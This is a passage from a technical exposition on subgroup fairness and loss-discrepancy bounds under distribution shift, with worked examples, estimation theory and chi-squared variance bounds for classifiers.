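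Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, explain why checking a short list of groups can miss serious problems. In their example, black men, black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population. A classifier gives a positive decision to every black man and white woman, and a negative decision to every black woman and white man. Half of each race and half of each sex receive a positive decision, so the classifier looks fair when race and sex are checked separately.

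The same pattern can make a shift bound fail. Suppose the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, and a classifier always errs on black women and white men and never on the others. Its average loss is 0.5, and so is its loss on each race and each sex. Every named group therefore has a discrepancy of zero, and the bound is 0.5 whatever the groups' weights. If black women and white men each grow to 45% of the population, and the other two combinations shrink to 5% each, the loss rises to 0.9. Each race and each sex still makes up half the population, but the shift has changed the mix within each of these four named groups, so it is not a tilt toward any of them.

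Kearns and colleagues respond with subgroup fairness, which protects a large class of groups defined by rules over the protected attributes. For each group, they multiply its share of the population by the absolute difference between its rate of positive decisions and the overall rate, and require every product to be at most a chosen limit. If the "loss" is 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one, the largest product is MWLD with w = π for groups in the class and w = 0 for the rest. Their version for false positive rates compares rates only among people whose true label is negative, and weights each group by the fraction of the whole population that belongs to the group and has a negative label.

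For zero-one loss, a group's share times its discrepancy is its surplus of mistakes per source case. In a sample of 1,000 source cases, group B has 60 mistakes among its 200 members. At the average error rate of 0.14, it would have 28, so its surplus is 32 mistakes, or 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032 per source case. Group A, the other 800 cases, must then have 32 fewer mistakes than it would at the average rate. So a group and everyone outside it always have the same score when w = π.

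The weight also prevents a very small group from having a high score. A 1% group scores at most 0.01, even if every decision about its members is wrong. Kearns and colleagues regard some such tolerance as necessary, because a finite sample contains too few members of the smallest groups to measure their rates accurately. In shift terms, subgroup fairness is the case k = 1, so it guards against a rare group nearly doubling but not against a tenfold rise.

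Even a limited class can contain far too many groups to check individually. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But by using linear regression as a search heuristic on data about US communities and crime, they trained classifiers with non-trivial accuracy and roughly equal false positive rates across groups defined by linear rules on 18 protected attributes. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that many common fairness algorithms satisfy constraints on single attributes but leave substantial violations in intersections of those attributes.

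Large-group fairness does not require a list of attributes. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) considers populations whose demographic groups the developer does not know. Khani and colleagues express its aim as a weight of 1 for every group with a share of at least α and 0 for every smaller group. Any group with a share of at least α may then become the whole population, and the bound is at least the highest average loss among those groups. This weight drops abruptly at α, whereas the weight π^k falls gradually as groups become smaller.

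A drawback of using every possible group is that, with zero-one loss, one of the groups consists of exactly the cases that the classifier gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues note that anyone could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to this group, so they restrict the class of groups in advance. Khani and colleagues allow this group, because their groups can depend on labels as well as inputs.

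If the overall error rate is 0.14, the group of all mistakes has a share of 0.14, a loss of 1 and a discrepancy of 0.86. With square-root weights, its weighted discrepancy is √0.14 × 0.86 = 0.322, and the bound rises from 0.212 to 0.462. No other group has a higher weighted discrepancy, because adding correct cases lowers the group's loss faster than it increases the weight, and removing mistakes only lowers the weight. The same calculation applies to any classifier with an error rate of 0.14, so developers cannot tell from MWLD over all groups whether the mistakes fall mainly on B or are spread evenly. To learn about demographic groups, they must give positive weights only to groups defined by demographic attributes.

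### When several groups change at once

The proposition covers one tilt at a time, but a real population may gain members of several groups and lose members of others. MWLD can still bound the loss if we build the new population in layers. The construction uses the reweighting ratio r, which is how many times as common a case is in the deployment population as in the source population.

In the three-group example, groups A, B and C have losses of 0.08, 0.14 and 0.30. The worst permitted mix changes their shares from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so the ratio r is 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.583 for A, 1.4 for B and 2 for C.

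This mix can be built in three layers. The first is the source population scaled by 0.583, which supplies all of A that the new population needs but too little of B and C. The second adds B and C together, in their source proportions, until B reaches its ratio of 1.4. The third adds C alone until it reaches its ratio of 2. Each layer contributes its share of the new population times its discrepancy to the rise in loss.

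| Layer | Part of the new population | Average loss | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.583 | 0.128 | 0 |
| B and C | (1.4 − 0.583) × 0.40 = 0.327 | 0.200 | 0.327 × 0.072 = 0.0235 |
| C alone | (2 − 1.4) × 0.15 = 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.090 × 0.172 = 0.0155 |

The parts sum to 1, and the contributions sum to 0.039, which is the exact rise from 0.128 to 0.167.

The same construction works for any change in which r has a smallest and a largest value. For each level t between them, take the set of cases for which r exceeds t. The new population is a mixture of the source population, with a weight equal to the smallest r, and all of these sets. A thin layer between t and t + dt contributes

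dt × share of the set × discrepancy of the set

to the rise. With k = 1, share times discrepancy is at most MWLD for every set that MWLD includes. Adding up the layers gives

rise in loss ≤ MWLD × (largest r − smallest r).

The formula is exact in the two-group example. When B's share doubles to 0.4, r is 2 for B and 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for A. MWLD with k = 1 is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. The bound on the rise is therefore 0.032 × 1.25 = 0.04, which equals the rise from 0.14 to 0.18 found earlier.

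With three groups, the bound is slightly higher than the exact rise in loss. The largest value of share times discrepancy is 0.40 × 0.072 = 0.0288, for B and C together. Multiplying by 2 − 0.583 gives a bound of 0.041, while the exact rise is 0.039. The total variation bound is 0.055.

To calculate MWLD, we must include every set that appears as a layer, and a layer may be a union of the original groups. In the example with two races and two sexes, each of the four combinations has a share of 0.25 and a discrepancy of 0.5 or −0.5, so its weighted discrepancy is 0.125. When black women and white men grow to 45% each, r is 1.8 for them and 0.2 for everyone else. Using only the individual combinations would give a bound of 0.125 × 1.6 = 0.20 on the rise in loss, but the loss rises by 0.40. Black women and white men together form a layer with a share of 0.5 and a weighted discrepancy of 0.25.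 Including this layer gives a bound of 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40, which equals the actual rise.

The union with the highest score is easy to find when the original groups do not overlap. With k = 1, it contains every group whose loss is above the average, and its score is the sum of those groups' scores. When groups are defined by a class of rules, such as "black and female", developers must check that the class contains the necessary unions or add them.

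Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group in a chosen class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends it to covariate shift, with a guarantee that similarly depends on how closely a chosen class of weights can match the true reweighting ratio.

### Rare groups and the range of r

The difference between the largest and smallest r is a poor measure of the shift when a rare group grows by a large factor. For example, we can add a fourth group, D, to the three-group population, with a share of 0.01 and a loss equal to the average, 0.128, while the other groups shrink in proportion. If D then grows to 0.05 and the others shrink in proportion, the average loss does not change. But r is 5 for D and 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96 for the others, a difference of 4.04, so the limit on the rise in average loss is 0.0285 × 4.04 = 0.115. The total variation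 distance is only 0.04, and multiplying it by the range of group losses, 0.22, gives a limit of 0.009.

A smaller k reduces this problem. A set's share times its discrepancy equals π^(1−k) times its weighted discrepancy, so developers can multiply each layer's thickness by π^(1−k), add up the results and multiply the total by MWLD to get the limit on the rise. With k = 1/2, D's layer has a thickness of 4.04 and a factor of √0.01 = 0.1, so the total is 0.404. MWLD is 0.066, from C, so the limit falls to 0.027. But for the three-group change without D, the limit is 0.050 with k = 1/2 and 0.041 with k = 1. Both limits are valid as long as MWLD includes the layers, so developers can calculate the limit for several values of k and use the lowest.

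The simple bound, source loss plus MWLD, holds whenever the total for the chosen k is at most 1. At k = 1, the condition is that the largest and smallest r differ by no more than 1, which is true, for instance, if no group grows by more than half or loses more than half of its share. At k = 1/2, the three-group change has a total of 0.6 × √0.15 + 0.817 × √0.40 = 0.75, so the simple bound covers it even though the change is not a single tilt. If the total exceeds 1, developers must multiply MWLD by the total before adding it to the source loss.

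If developers give weight to every possible group, including those that depend on labels, they don't need to check for missing unions. The formula then also covers changes inside demographic groups, as long as r stays within the stated range for every kind of case. With zero-one loss, however, the bound becomes much looser. At an error rate of 0.14 and k = 1, MWLD over all groups is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120. If r ranges from 0.75 to 2, as it does when B doubles, the bound on the loss is 0.14 + 0.120 × 1.25 = 0.29, compared with 0.18 when the developers know that only the shares of A and B will change.

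## Estimating the discrepancy from a finite sample

The bounds based on MWLD use true losses, which developers must estimate from test cases. This is harder than estimating the losses of a few named groups because MWLD may cover every possible group, and even ten test cases can form 1,023 groups. Khani and colleagues show that the weights determine whether developers can estimate MWLD from a sample and how quickly a computer can find the worst group.

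### Why equal weights make estimation impossible

Suppose every group with a share above zero has a weight of 1, as when k = 0. Khani and colleagues prove that no method can then estimate MWLD reliably if the classifier has a loss of 0 on some possible case and 1 on another.

The proof compares two populations that we can rarely distinguish using a sample. In the first, for example, all losses are between 0.2 and 0.4 and the average is 0.3, so MWLD is at most 0.1. The second is the same except that 0.001% of cases are replaced, half by cases with a loss of 0 and half by cases with a loss of 1. The average hardly changes, but the cases with a loss of 1 form a group with a discrepancy of 0.7, so MWLD rises to 0.7.

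A sample of 10,000 cases from the second population has probability 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905, of containing none of the replacements, in which case it looks just like a sample from the first. Suppose a method's estimate is within 0.1 of the true value, and therefore at most 0.2, for 95% of samples from the first population. Its estimate must then also be at most 0.2 for at least 0.905 × 0.95 = 86% of samples from the second population, where the true value is 0.7. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because for any sample size, the fraction of replacements can be so small that the sample will probably miss them all.

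The general proof adds one group of cases with a loss of 0 and another with a loss of 1 because the average loss can't be close to both. At least one of the new groups must therefore have a discrepancy of 0.5 or more.

Weights that get smaller as a group gets smaller make these rare cases less important. In the example, the cases with a loss of 1 have a share of 0.000005. With w = √π, their weighted discrepancy is 0.0022 × 0.7 = 0.0016, so missing them hardly matters. With w = π^0.1, the weighted discrepancy is 0.21, so a very small positive k can leave much of the problem in place.

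Developers can also keep a weight of 1 if they choose a limited collection of groups in advance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) gives a bootstrap method for this, which resamples the test data many times to see how much the estimates vary. In large samples, the confidence bounds hold for all the chosen groups at once with the stated probability. A rescaled version gives usable bounds over a much wider range of group sizes, but its bounds for the largest groups are looser.

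Rare groups still take many cases to measure if their weight does not shrink with their share. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a sample size sufficient to control a fairness gap between two groups. Other things being equal, this size is proportional to (1/p + 1/q)², where p and q are the groups' shares. The factor is 16 for two equal groups and 123 for groups of 10% and 90%, so the sufficient sample size is nearly eight times as large for the unequal split.

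### Why a cap on the reweighting ratio may not be enough

Another way to restrict the shift is to cap the reweighting ratio r at some number B. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cap alone can be too weak to certify a system's performance on one particular deployment population.

The system answers some queries automatically and declines the rest. Its operator has n labelled cases from the source population and m unlabelled ones from the deployment population. The two populations differ by a covariate shift, and the operator knows only that r is at most B.

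A certification procedure must either choose an acceptance threshold from a list fixed in advance or refuse to certify any of them. Certifying a threshold means claiming that the system will answer at least a fraction β of deployment queries and that at most a fraction α of its answers will be wrong. The probability of a false certificate must be at most δ, whatever the populations are.

The impossibility result applies when α and β are both 1/2, B is at least 2, δ is at most 1/8 and the list contains two particular thresholds. For any such procedure and any n and m, there are populations for which one of the thresholds meets both requirements by a margin, but the procedure refuses at least half the time.

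The proof divides part of the input space into many small pairs of cells. Suppose the system errs on 60% of cases in one cell of each pair and 40% in the other. At deployment, one cell in each pair becomes 1.5 times as common and the other becomes half as common. The error rate across the pairs is then (1.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.55 if the riskier cells become more common, and 0.45 if the safer ones do.

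Labelled source cases show which cells are riskier, and deployment cases show which cells are growing. To learn whether the riskier cells are the ones growing, the operator needs both kinds of data from the same pair. But if there are enough pairs, probably no pair will appear in both samples. As in the proof by Khani and colleagues, the populations differ in a detail too fine to detect from the sample.

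Certification becomes possible again if the operator knows r exactly. It is also possible if the operator divides the inputs into cells before seeing the data and r is constant within each cell. Under covariate shift, this is the fixed-groups assumption with the cells as groups. (Liu and colleagues call r the "weights", but these are different from the group weights w in MWLD.)

Estimating r for each cell takes a lot of data. In simulations of 1,024 settings, a method that knew r issued certificates in 583, while a method that estimated r issued them in only 8. Neither issued a false certificate. In another test, with about a million cases, the method that estimated r always issued a certificate with 4 cells, did so 72% of the time with 8, and never did with 16.

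The MWLD bound avoids the impossibility result because it covers the worst permitted shift without estimating which shift has occurred. This also makes the bound more pessimistic. In the same 1,024 settings, a worst-case baseline produced no certificates.

### Finding the worst group by sorting

For weights of the form w = π^k, with k above 0 and at most 1, Khani and colleagues use a plug-in estimator, which puts the sample's shares and average losses into the definition of MWLD in place of the true ones. The number of groups doubles with every extra case, but a program needs to check only a few of them:

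1. Calculate the loss on each of the n cases, and the average over all of them.
2. Sort the cases from the highest loss to the lowest.
3. For each t from 1 to n − 1, cut the list after the first t cases and calculate the average loss above and below the cut.
4. For each of these groups, multiply the absolute difference from the overall average by the group's share to the power k. The largest result is the estimate.

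An exchange argument shows that no other group can have a higher score. If a group with above-average loss leaves out a case with a higher loss than one of its members, swapping the two raises the group's average loss without changing its size or weight, so the score rises. Repeating such swaps produces the group of that size with the highest losses, which is the top segment of the list. For a group with below-average loss, the opposite swaps produce a bottom segment. Steps 3 and 4 cover segments of every size, so they find the maximum.

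Sorting n cases takes time proportional to n log n, or roughly 20 million steps for a million cases. Running totals then give each segment's average in a single step.

Consider ten cases with losses of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Their average is 0.30. The table shows the scores for k = 1/2:

| Cases in segment | Average of highest losses | Score | Average of lowest losses | Score |
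|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.190 | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.246 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.237 | 0.067 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.190 | 0.075 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.156 | 0.080 | 0.156 |
| 6 | 0.450 | 0.116 | 0.100 | 0.155 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.084 | 0.114 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 0.363 | 0.056 | 0.163 | 0.123 |
| 9 | 0.328 | 0.026 | 0.233 | 0.063 |

The top two cases have the highest score, √0.2 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.246. If we ignore sampling error, the shift bound is 0.30 + 0.246 = 0.546.

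The worst group depends on k. When k = 1, it is the top three cases, and its score is 0.3 × 0.433 = 0.130. When k = 0.1, it is the single worst case, and its score is 0.794 × 0.6 = 0.477. Khani and colleagues also find in real data that the group that determines MWLD shrinks as k falls. The estimate then depends on fewer cases, so chance affects it more.

The best cut never has to separate cases with the same loss. As a top segment takes in tied cases one at a time, its score cannot rise and then fall, so the score is highest either before the first tied case or after the last. The worst group can therefore always be taken to be everyone on one side of some cut-off loss, which the convergence proof relies on.

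The same method works when groups may depend only on chosen attributes. Developers average the losses within each cell (each combination of attribute values), sort the cells by average loss and check the top and bottom segments. The proof needs another step because cells differ in size, so a swap may change the group's weight. If a group could include part of a cell, the highest-loss group of any given share would consist of whole cells from the top of the list and part of the next one. By the argument about ties, the score is highest when the group includes either none or all of that next cell.

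Khani and colleagues divide the Income dataset, drawn from US census records, by five categories of race, three of age and two of sex. This gives 30 cells and more than a billion possible groups, but only 29 places to cut the sorted list. Searching all groups is easier than searching the limited classes of rules that Kearns and colleagues study, because the swaps are always allowed.

### How many cases the guarantee requires

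Theorem 1 in the paper by Khani and colleagues states how many independent cases are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the true MWLD with probability at least 1 − δ. The number is a constant times

log(1/δ) / ε^(2 + 2/k).

Halving the error in the estimated discrepancy takes 16 times as many cases when k = 1, 64 times as many when k = 1/2 and 1,024 times as many when k = 1/4. For an ordinary average, it takes 4 times as many.

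The proof handles underestimates and overestimates separately. To limit underestimates, it considers the group with the highest true score, whose share is π. This group does not depend on the sample, so standard inequalities for a single group apply. They limit the error to

√(108 ln(18/δ) / (nπ)).

The group's true score also can't exceed its weight, π^k, so the estimate can't be too low by more than that. As π grows, the first limit falls and the second rises. The smaller of the two is therefore largest where they are equal, at

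(108 ln(18/δ) / n)^(k/(2k+1)).

Overestimates are harder to limit because the sample itself picks out the group. With so many candidates, the one with the highest score has probably benefited from chance. But the sorting argument shows that this group lies on one side of a cut-off, so the proof only needs to cover every possible cut-off at once. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the fraction of the sample below the cut-off and the fraction of the population below it. The first limit then has π² in place of π, and combining it with π^k gives

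(108 ln(18/δ) / n)^(k/(2k+2)).

This is the larger of the two error terms, so it determines the sample size in the theorem.

The constants make the guarantee very weak in practice. For δ = 0.05, 108 × ln(360) is about 636. With 10,000 cases and k = 1/2, the error term is (636 / 10,000)^(1/6), or about 0.63. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 636 × 20^6, or about 4 × 10^10 cases. The table gives the same calculation for other values of k:

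| k | Error term for 10,000 cases | Cases for an error of 0.05 | Highest possible MWLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 × 10^8 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.63 | 4 × 10^10 | 0.385 |
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 6.5 × 10^15 | 0.535 |

The last column follows from each group being part of the average. A group with a share of π can have a discrepancy of at most 1 − π, so its score is at most π^k × (1 − π). For k = 1/2, this limit is highest at π = 1/3, where it is 0.385. An error term of 0.63 exceeds that maximum, so it adds nothing to what developers know before they collect data. The error term falls below 0.385 only at about 200,000 cases.

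A shift bound fails only if the estimate is too low, so developers can use the smaller error term for underestimates. For k = 1/2 and 10,000 cases, this term is (636 / 10,000)^(1/4), or about 0.50, which is still too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 10^8 cases. By contrast, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only about 0.012 for the average loss in a sample of 10,000.

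### Why the real error is probably smaller

The theorem gives a number of cases that is always enough, but typical errors can be much smaller than its bound. The proof bounds the error in a group's weight and the error in its average loss separately, then adds the two bounds. But the score multiplies each group's average loss by its weight, and the groups with the noisiest averages have the smallest weights, which reduces the effect of that noise on the score.

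For example, a 1% group has about 100 members in a sample of 10,000. The standard error of its average loss is at most 0.5 / √100 = 0.05, and multiplying by the weight √0.01 gives 0.005. For a group that makes up half the population, the standard error is at most 0.5 / √5,000 = 0.0071, and multiplying by √0.5 again gives 0.005. With square-root weights, this part of the error is therefore about the same for groups of any size. (The weight also varies with the sample, which adds an error of similar size.)

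With k = 1/4, however, the result is 0.316 × 0.05 = 0.016 for the 1% group and about 0.028 for a 0.1% group. These figures are approximations for one group chosen in advance, so they do not replace a proved margin, but they show why a small k makes MWLD harder to estimate.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality also makes the bound more pessimistic, because it allows the same error in every group's share even though the measured shares of small groups vary less. According to *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026), the strongest inequalities in the family developed by Vapnik and Chervonenkis measure each deviation relative to the size of the quantity being estimated.

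*Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) restates one of these with explicit constants. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, it implies that the actual count in a group defined by a cut-off falls short of its expected count, c, by at most 2 × √(ln 20,001 + ln 160) × √c, or about 7.7√c. For a 1% group, this limit is 77 cases, compared with 136 under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives the smaller limit for groups larger than about 3%.

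### Train-test gaps on four datasets

Khani and colleagues also compared estimates of MWLD from training and test data. They fitted a logistic regression to each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime |
| Income | 48,842 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year |
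| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether a person has a good credit rating |
| COMPAS_5 | 7,214 | Whether an offender will reoffend within two years |

The experiments generally used 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing, but kept the split supplied with the Income data. For the small German dataset, the results were averaged over ten random splits. The gap between MWLD on the training and test data was larger for smaller k, as expected from the theorem.

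The experiment supports the ranking of the values of k but does not test the theorem's error terms. The Communities and Crime test set has about 600 cases, fewer than the 636 that the proof requires at δ = 0.05. COMPAS_5 has roughly 2,160 test cases, but its error term at k = 1/2 is 0.82, more than twice the highest possible MWLD.

A train-test gap also arises partly because estimates from any two samples differ by chance and partly because a classifier usually does better on the cases it learned from. Comparing two separate test sets would isolate the sampling error that the theorem describes.

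### Why the test data must be new to the classifier

The theorem assumes that developers fix the classifier before drawing the n cases. If they train it on those cases, its losses on them no longer represent its losses on new cases. In the extreme case, the classifier memorises the n cases and has a loss of 0 on each. The average loss and the estimated MWLD are then both 0, so the shift bound is 0, however often the classifier errs on new cases. A larger sample would not correct this if the classifier memorised it too.

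Developers who calculate the bound for several values of k and use the lowest should divide δ among those values, as they would among separate groups, so that all the bounds hold at once.

Developers may also use the sorted list to look for a vulnerable group. If most of the highest losses belong to people over 65, for instance, developers may add that group to their list of groups and measure its loss. They should measure it on fresh cases, because they chose the group for its high losses in the first sample, and some of those may be due to chance.

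## Loss variance as a bound that needs less data

The guarantee that Khani and colleagues prove for estimates of MWLD is too weak to use at ordinary sample sizes. The loss variance, which is the average squared distance between individual losses and the population's average loss, is much easier to estimate because it does not require searching for the worst group. Its square root, the standard deviation, is never smaller than MWLD with k = 1/2, so developers can substitute it for MWLD and get a higher but still valid bound.

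### How the standard deviation relates to MWLD

Take any group with a share of π and a discrepancy of d. The average loss outside the group is then πd / (1 − π) below the overall average. If everyone had the average loss of their own side, inside or outside the group, the variance would be

π × d² + (1 − π) × (πd / (1 − π))² = πd² / (1 − π).

The full loss variance equals this amount plus the average variance within the two sides, so it is at least πd² / (1 − π), which is at least πd². Taking square roots shows that √π × |d| is at most the standard deviation of the loss. This holds for every group, including the one that determines MWLD.

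The ten losses used earlier to find the worst group average 0.30. Their squared deviations from that average sum to 0.915, so the variance is 0.0915 and the standard deviation is 0.302, compared with an MWLD of 0.246. If we ignore sampling error, replacing MWLD with the standard deviation raises the shift bound from 0.546 to 0.602.

Khani and colleagues also prove an inequality in the other direction (their Proposition 2):

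standard deviation ≤ MWLD × √(2 − 4 ln MWLD).

The proof bounds the share of cases that can have extreme losses. The cases whose loss is at least u above the average form a group with a discrepancy of at least u, so u times the square root of their share is at most MWLD. Their share is therefore at most MWLD² / u², and it also can't exceed 1. The part of the variance due to above-average losses is the integral of 2u times this share, for u from 0 to 1. Using the bound of 1 up to u = MWLD and MWLD² / u² beyond it shows that this part is at most MWLD² × (1 − 2 ln MWLD). Below-average losses contribute at most the same amount, and adding the two gives the inequality.

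For the ten losses, this upper limit is 0.246 × √(2 + 4 × 1.403) = 0.679. This is not useful in practice, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5. The limit drops below 0.5 only when MWLD is below about 0.165. But the inequality does show that the standard deviation can't be many times larger than MWLD. It is at most 2.8 times MWLD when MWLD is 0.246, and at most 4.5 times MWLD when MWLD is 0.01.

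### A bound for any reweighting

The standard deviation also gives a bound that does not require the shift to be a tilt. Let r again be the reweighting ratio. The new average loss is the source average of r × loss. Since r itself averages 1 over the source population,

rise in loss = average of (r − 1) × (loss − average loss).

According to the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

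rise in loss ≤ √(χ² × loss variance),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (r − 1)², or the variance of the reweighting ratio. Any number of groups may grow or shrink at once, and they may overlap. Within-group changes are covered too, provided that the value of χ² takes them into account. The only kind of change the formula excludes is one that brings in cases with no counterpart in the source population, for which r would be infinite.

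Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, state the bound for a chi-square ball, which is the set of all populations whose χ² from a starting population is at most a chosen radius. Their starting population is the sample, and their radius shrinks as the sample grows, because they use the ball to allow for sampling error rather than for a shift. De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, works with a known population and a fixed radius. He derives the lowest average that any quantity can have within the ball, and applying his formula to the negative of the loss gives the highest average loss. A radius taken from this literature may need converting, because definitions differ. Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of ½ in their definition, so their radius of 0.5 corresponds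 to a χ² of 1 here.

Both papers also show when the bound is exact. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality if r − 1 is proportional to the loss minus its average. This reweighting is possible as long as r isn't negative for the cases with the lowest loss, so √χ² can be at most the standard deviation divided by the gap between the average and lowest losses. For the ten losses, this is 0.302 / 0.25 = 1.21, so the bound is exact for any χ² up to 1.46. At χ² = 1, the worst reweighting makes the case with a loss of 0.9 about 2.98 times as common and the cases with a loss of 0.05 about 0.17 times as common. This raises the average loss to 0.602, equal to the bound.

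For larger shifts, the formula overstates the worst case. At χ² = 4, it gives 0.30 + 2 × 0.302 = 0.905, although no case has a loss above 0.9. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a formula that remains exact. Choose a cut-off η and calculate how far each loss exceeds it, counting losses below the cut-off as zero. Then

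new loss ≤ η + √(1 + χ²) × √(average squared excess over η).

This also follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, because the average of r² is 1 + χ². Every cut-off gives a valid bound, and the lowest bound is the true worst case. For the ten losses and χ² = 4, the best cut-off is about 0.493. Three losses exceed it, the average squared excess is 0.0260, and the bound is 0.493 + 2.236 × 0.161 = 0.854.

### Choosing a value for χ²

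If only the shares of non-overlapping groups change, χ² is the sum over groups of (new share − old share)² / old share. For a tilt that raises one group's share from π to w, this simplifies to

χ² = (w − π)² / (π(1 − π)).

With the square-root weight w = √π, it becomes (1 − √π) / (1 + √π), which is always below 1. Adding a full standard deviation to the source loss therefore covers the tilts for which Khani and colleagues designed the MWLD bound, along with every other change with a χ² of at most 1. Within that limit, a 1% group can grow to 10.9% of the population and a 20% group to 60%.

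Developers who don't know which group will grow can choose a χ² large enough to allow any group above a certain size to become the whole population. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* uses (1/α − 1)² for a group with a share of α, which is 16 when α is 0.2. A smaller value is enough for any group that makes up less than half of the population. When the group becomes the whole population, the ratio r can't exceed 1/α, so the average of r² is at most 1/α and χ² is at most 1/α − 1, which is 4 when α is 0.2.

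### Estimating the standard deviation

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that for n independent losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true standard deviation ≤ sample standard deviation + √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1)).

The sample variance here divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by n − 1. The same margin applies in the other direction, so an interval that limits both errors, which is the version Khani and colleagues quote, uses ln(2/δ). With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the error is at most √(2 × 3.69 / 9,999) = 0.027. About 3,000 cases are enough to limit the error to 0.05. The guarantee for MWLD with k = 1/2 needs about 4 × 10^10 cases to reach that same limit.

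The margin doesn't depend on how spread out the losses are, which is unusual for an estimate of spread. Maurer and Pontil show that changing one case can lower n times the sample variance by at most 1, and that the squares of these reductions, summed over all cases, are little more than n times the sample variance. So when the variance is small, individual cases can't change it much. The typical error of the sample variance shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation, and taking the square root cancels this dependence.

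A complete bound also needs a margin for the average loss. Suppose that 10,000 test cases have an average loss of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.302, as the ten losses do. If each of the two upper limits has a failure probability of 0.025, the margins are 0.014 for the average and 0.027 for the standard deviation. The bound for χ² = 1 then rises from 0.602 to about 0.643.

Maurer and Pontil's result allows for the largest variation in squared distances that is consistent with the variance. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, get a tighter margin by estimating this variation from the data. In large samples from a population with the same distribution as the ten losses, their margin would be less than a fifth of Maurer and Pontil's. In simulations with one uniform and two beta distributions, their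 intervals were narrower than Maurer and Pontil's in every case. One version of their method stays valid even if developers check the result repeatedly as test cases arrive and stop whenever they like.

### The price with zero-one loss

For zero-one loss, the loss variance is simply the error rate times one minus the error rate. In the two-group example, it is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204, and the standard deviation is 0.347. Raising B's share to 0.447 has a χ² of 0.247² / 0.16 = 0.382, so the bound is

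0.14 + √0.382 × 0.347 = 0.14 + 0.214 = 0.354.

The true loss after this change is 0.189. The bound is much higher because the loss variance depends only on how many mistakes there are, not on how they are divided between A and B. The reweighting that reaches 0.354 makes every mistake about 2.5 times as common, whichever group it belongs to. The formula allows this reweighting even if developers know that only the shares of A and B will change.

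If B's new share is known, the overall error rate alone gives a bound below 0.354. The worst case in the knapsack method of Kulynych and Asoodeh is that B accounts for all the mistakes. B's loss is then 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.70, and the bound is 0.447 × 0.70 = 0.313. But that method requires each group's loss to stay fixed. The 0.354 bound remains valid even if the mix of cases within A or B also changes, as long as χ² for the whole change is no more than 0.382.

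According to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, the chi-square bound is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. Zero-one loss usually varies more within groups. Even in group B, which has a high error rate, 70% of cases have a loss of 0 and the rest have a loss of 1.

### Coarse loss variance

Developers who accept the fixed-groups assumption can remove the variation within groups from the calculation. They choose some attributes, such as age and sex, that divide the population into cells. The coarse loss variance, a term from Khani and colleagues, is the variance of the cells' average losses, with each cell weighted by its share:

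coarse loss variance = sum over cells of share × (cell loss − average loss)².

It can't exceed the full loss variance. The inequalities between MWLD and the standard deviation also apply to it when MWLD is restricted to groups that depend only on the chosen attributes.

The shift bound carries over too. If r is constant within each cell, the rise in loss is the average of (r − 1) × (cell loss − average loss), and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

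rise in loss ≤ √(χ² × coarse loss variance).

With A and B as the cells, the coarse loss variance is 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064, and its square root is 0.08. The bound is 0.14 + 0.618 × 0.08 = 0.189, which is the exact loss at B's new share. De Bock's formula for two values gives the same answer. With two cells, r − 1 and the discrepancies are proportional, so the bound is exact for any increase in B's share, up to 100%.

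With more cells, the bound is somewhat loose. In the three-group example, the worst permitted mix raises the loss from 0.128 to 0.167. The χ² for this mix is 0.25² / 0.60 + 0.10² / 0.25 + 0.15² / 0.15 = 0.294, and the coarse loss variance is 0.00586. The bound on the rise is therefore √(0.294 × 0.00586) = 0.0415, compared with an actual rise of 0.039. Using the full variance of zero-one loss would give a bound of 0.181.

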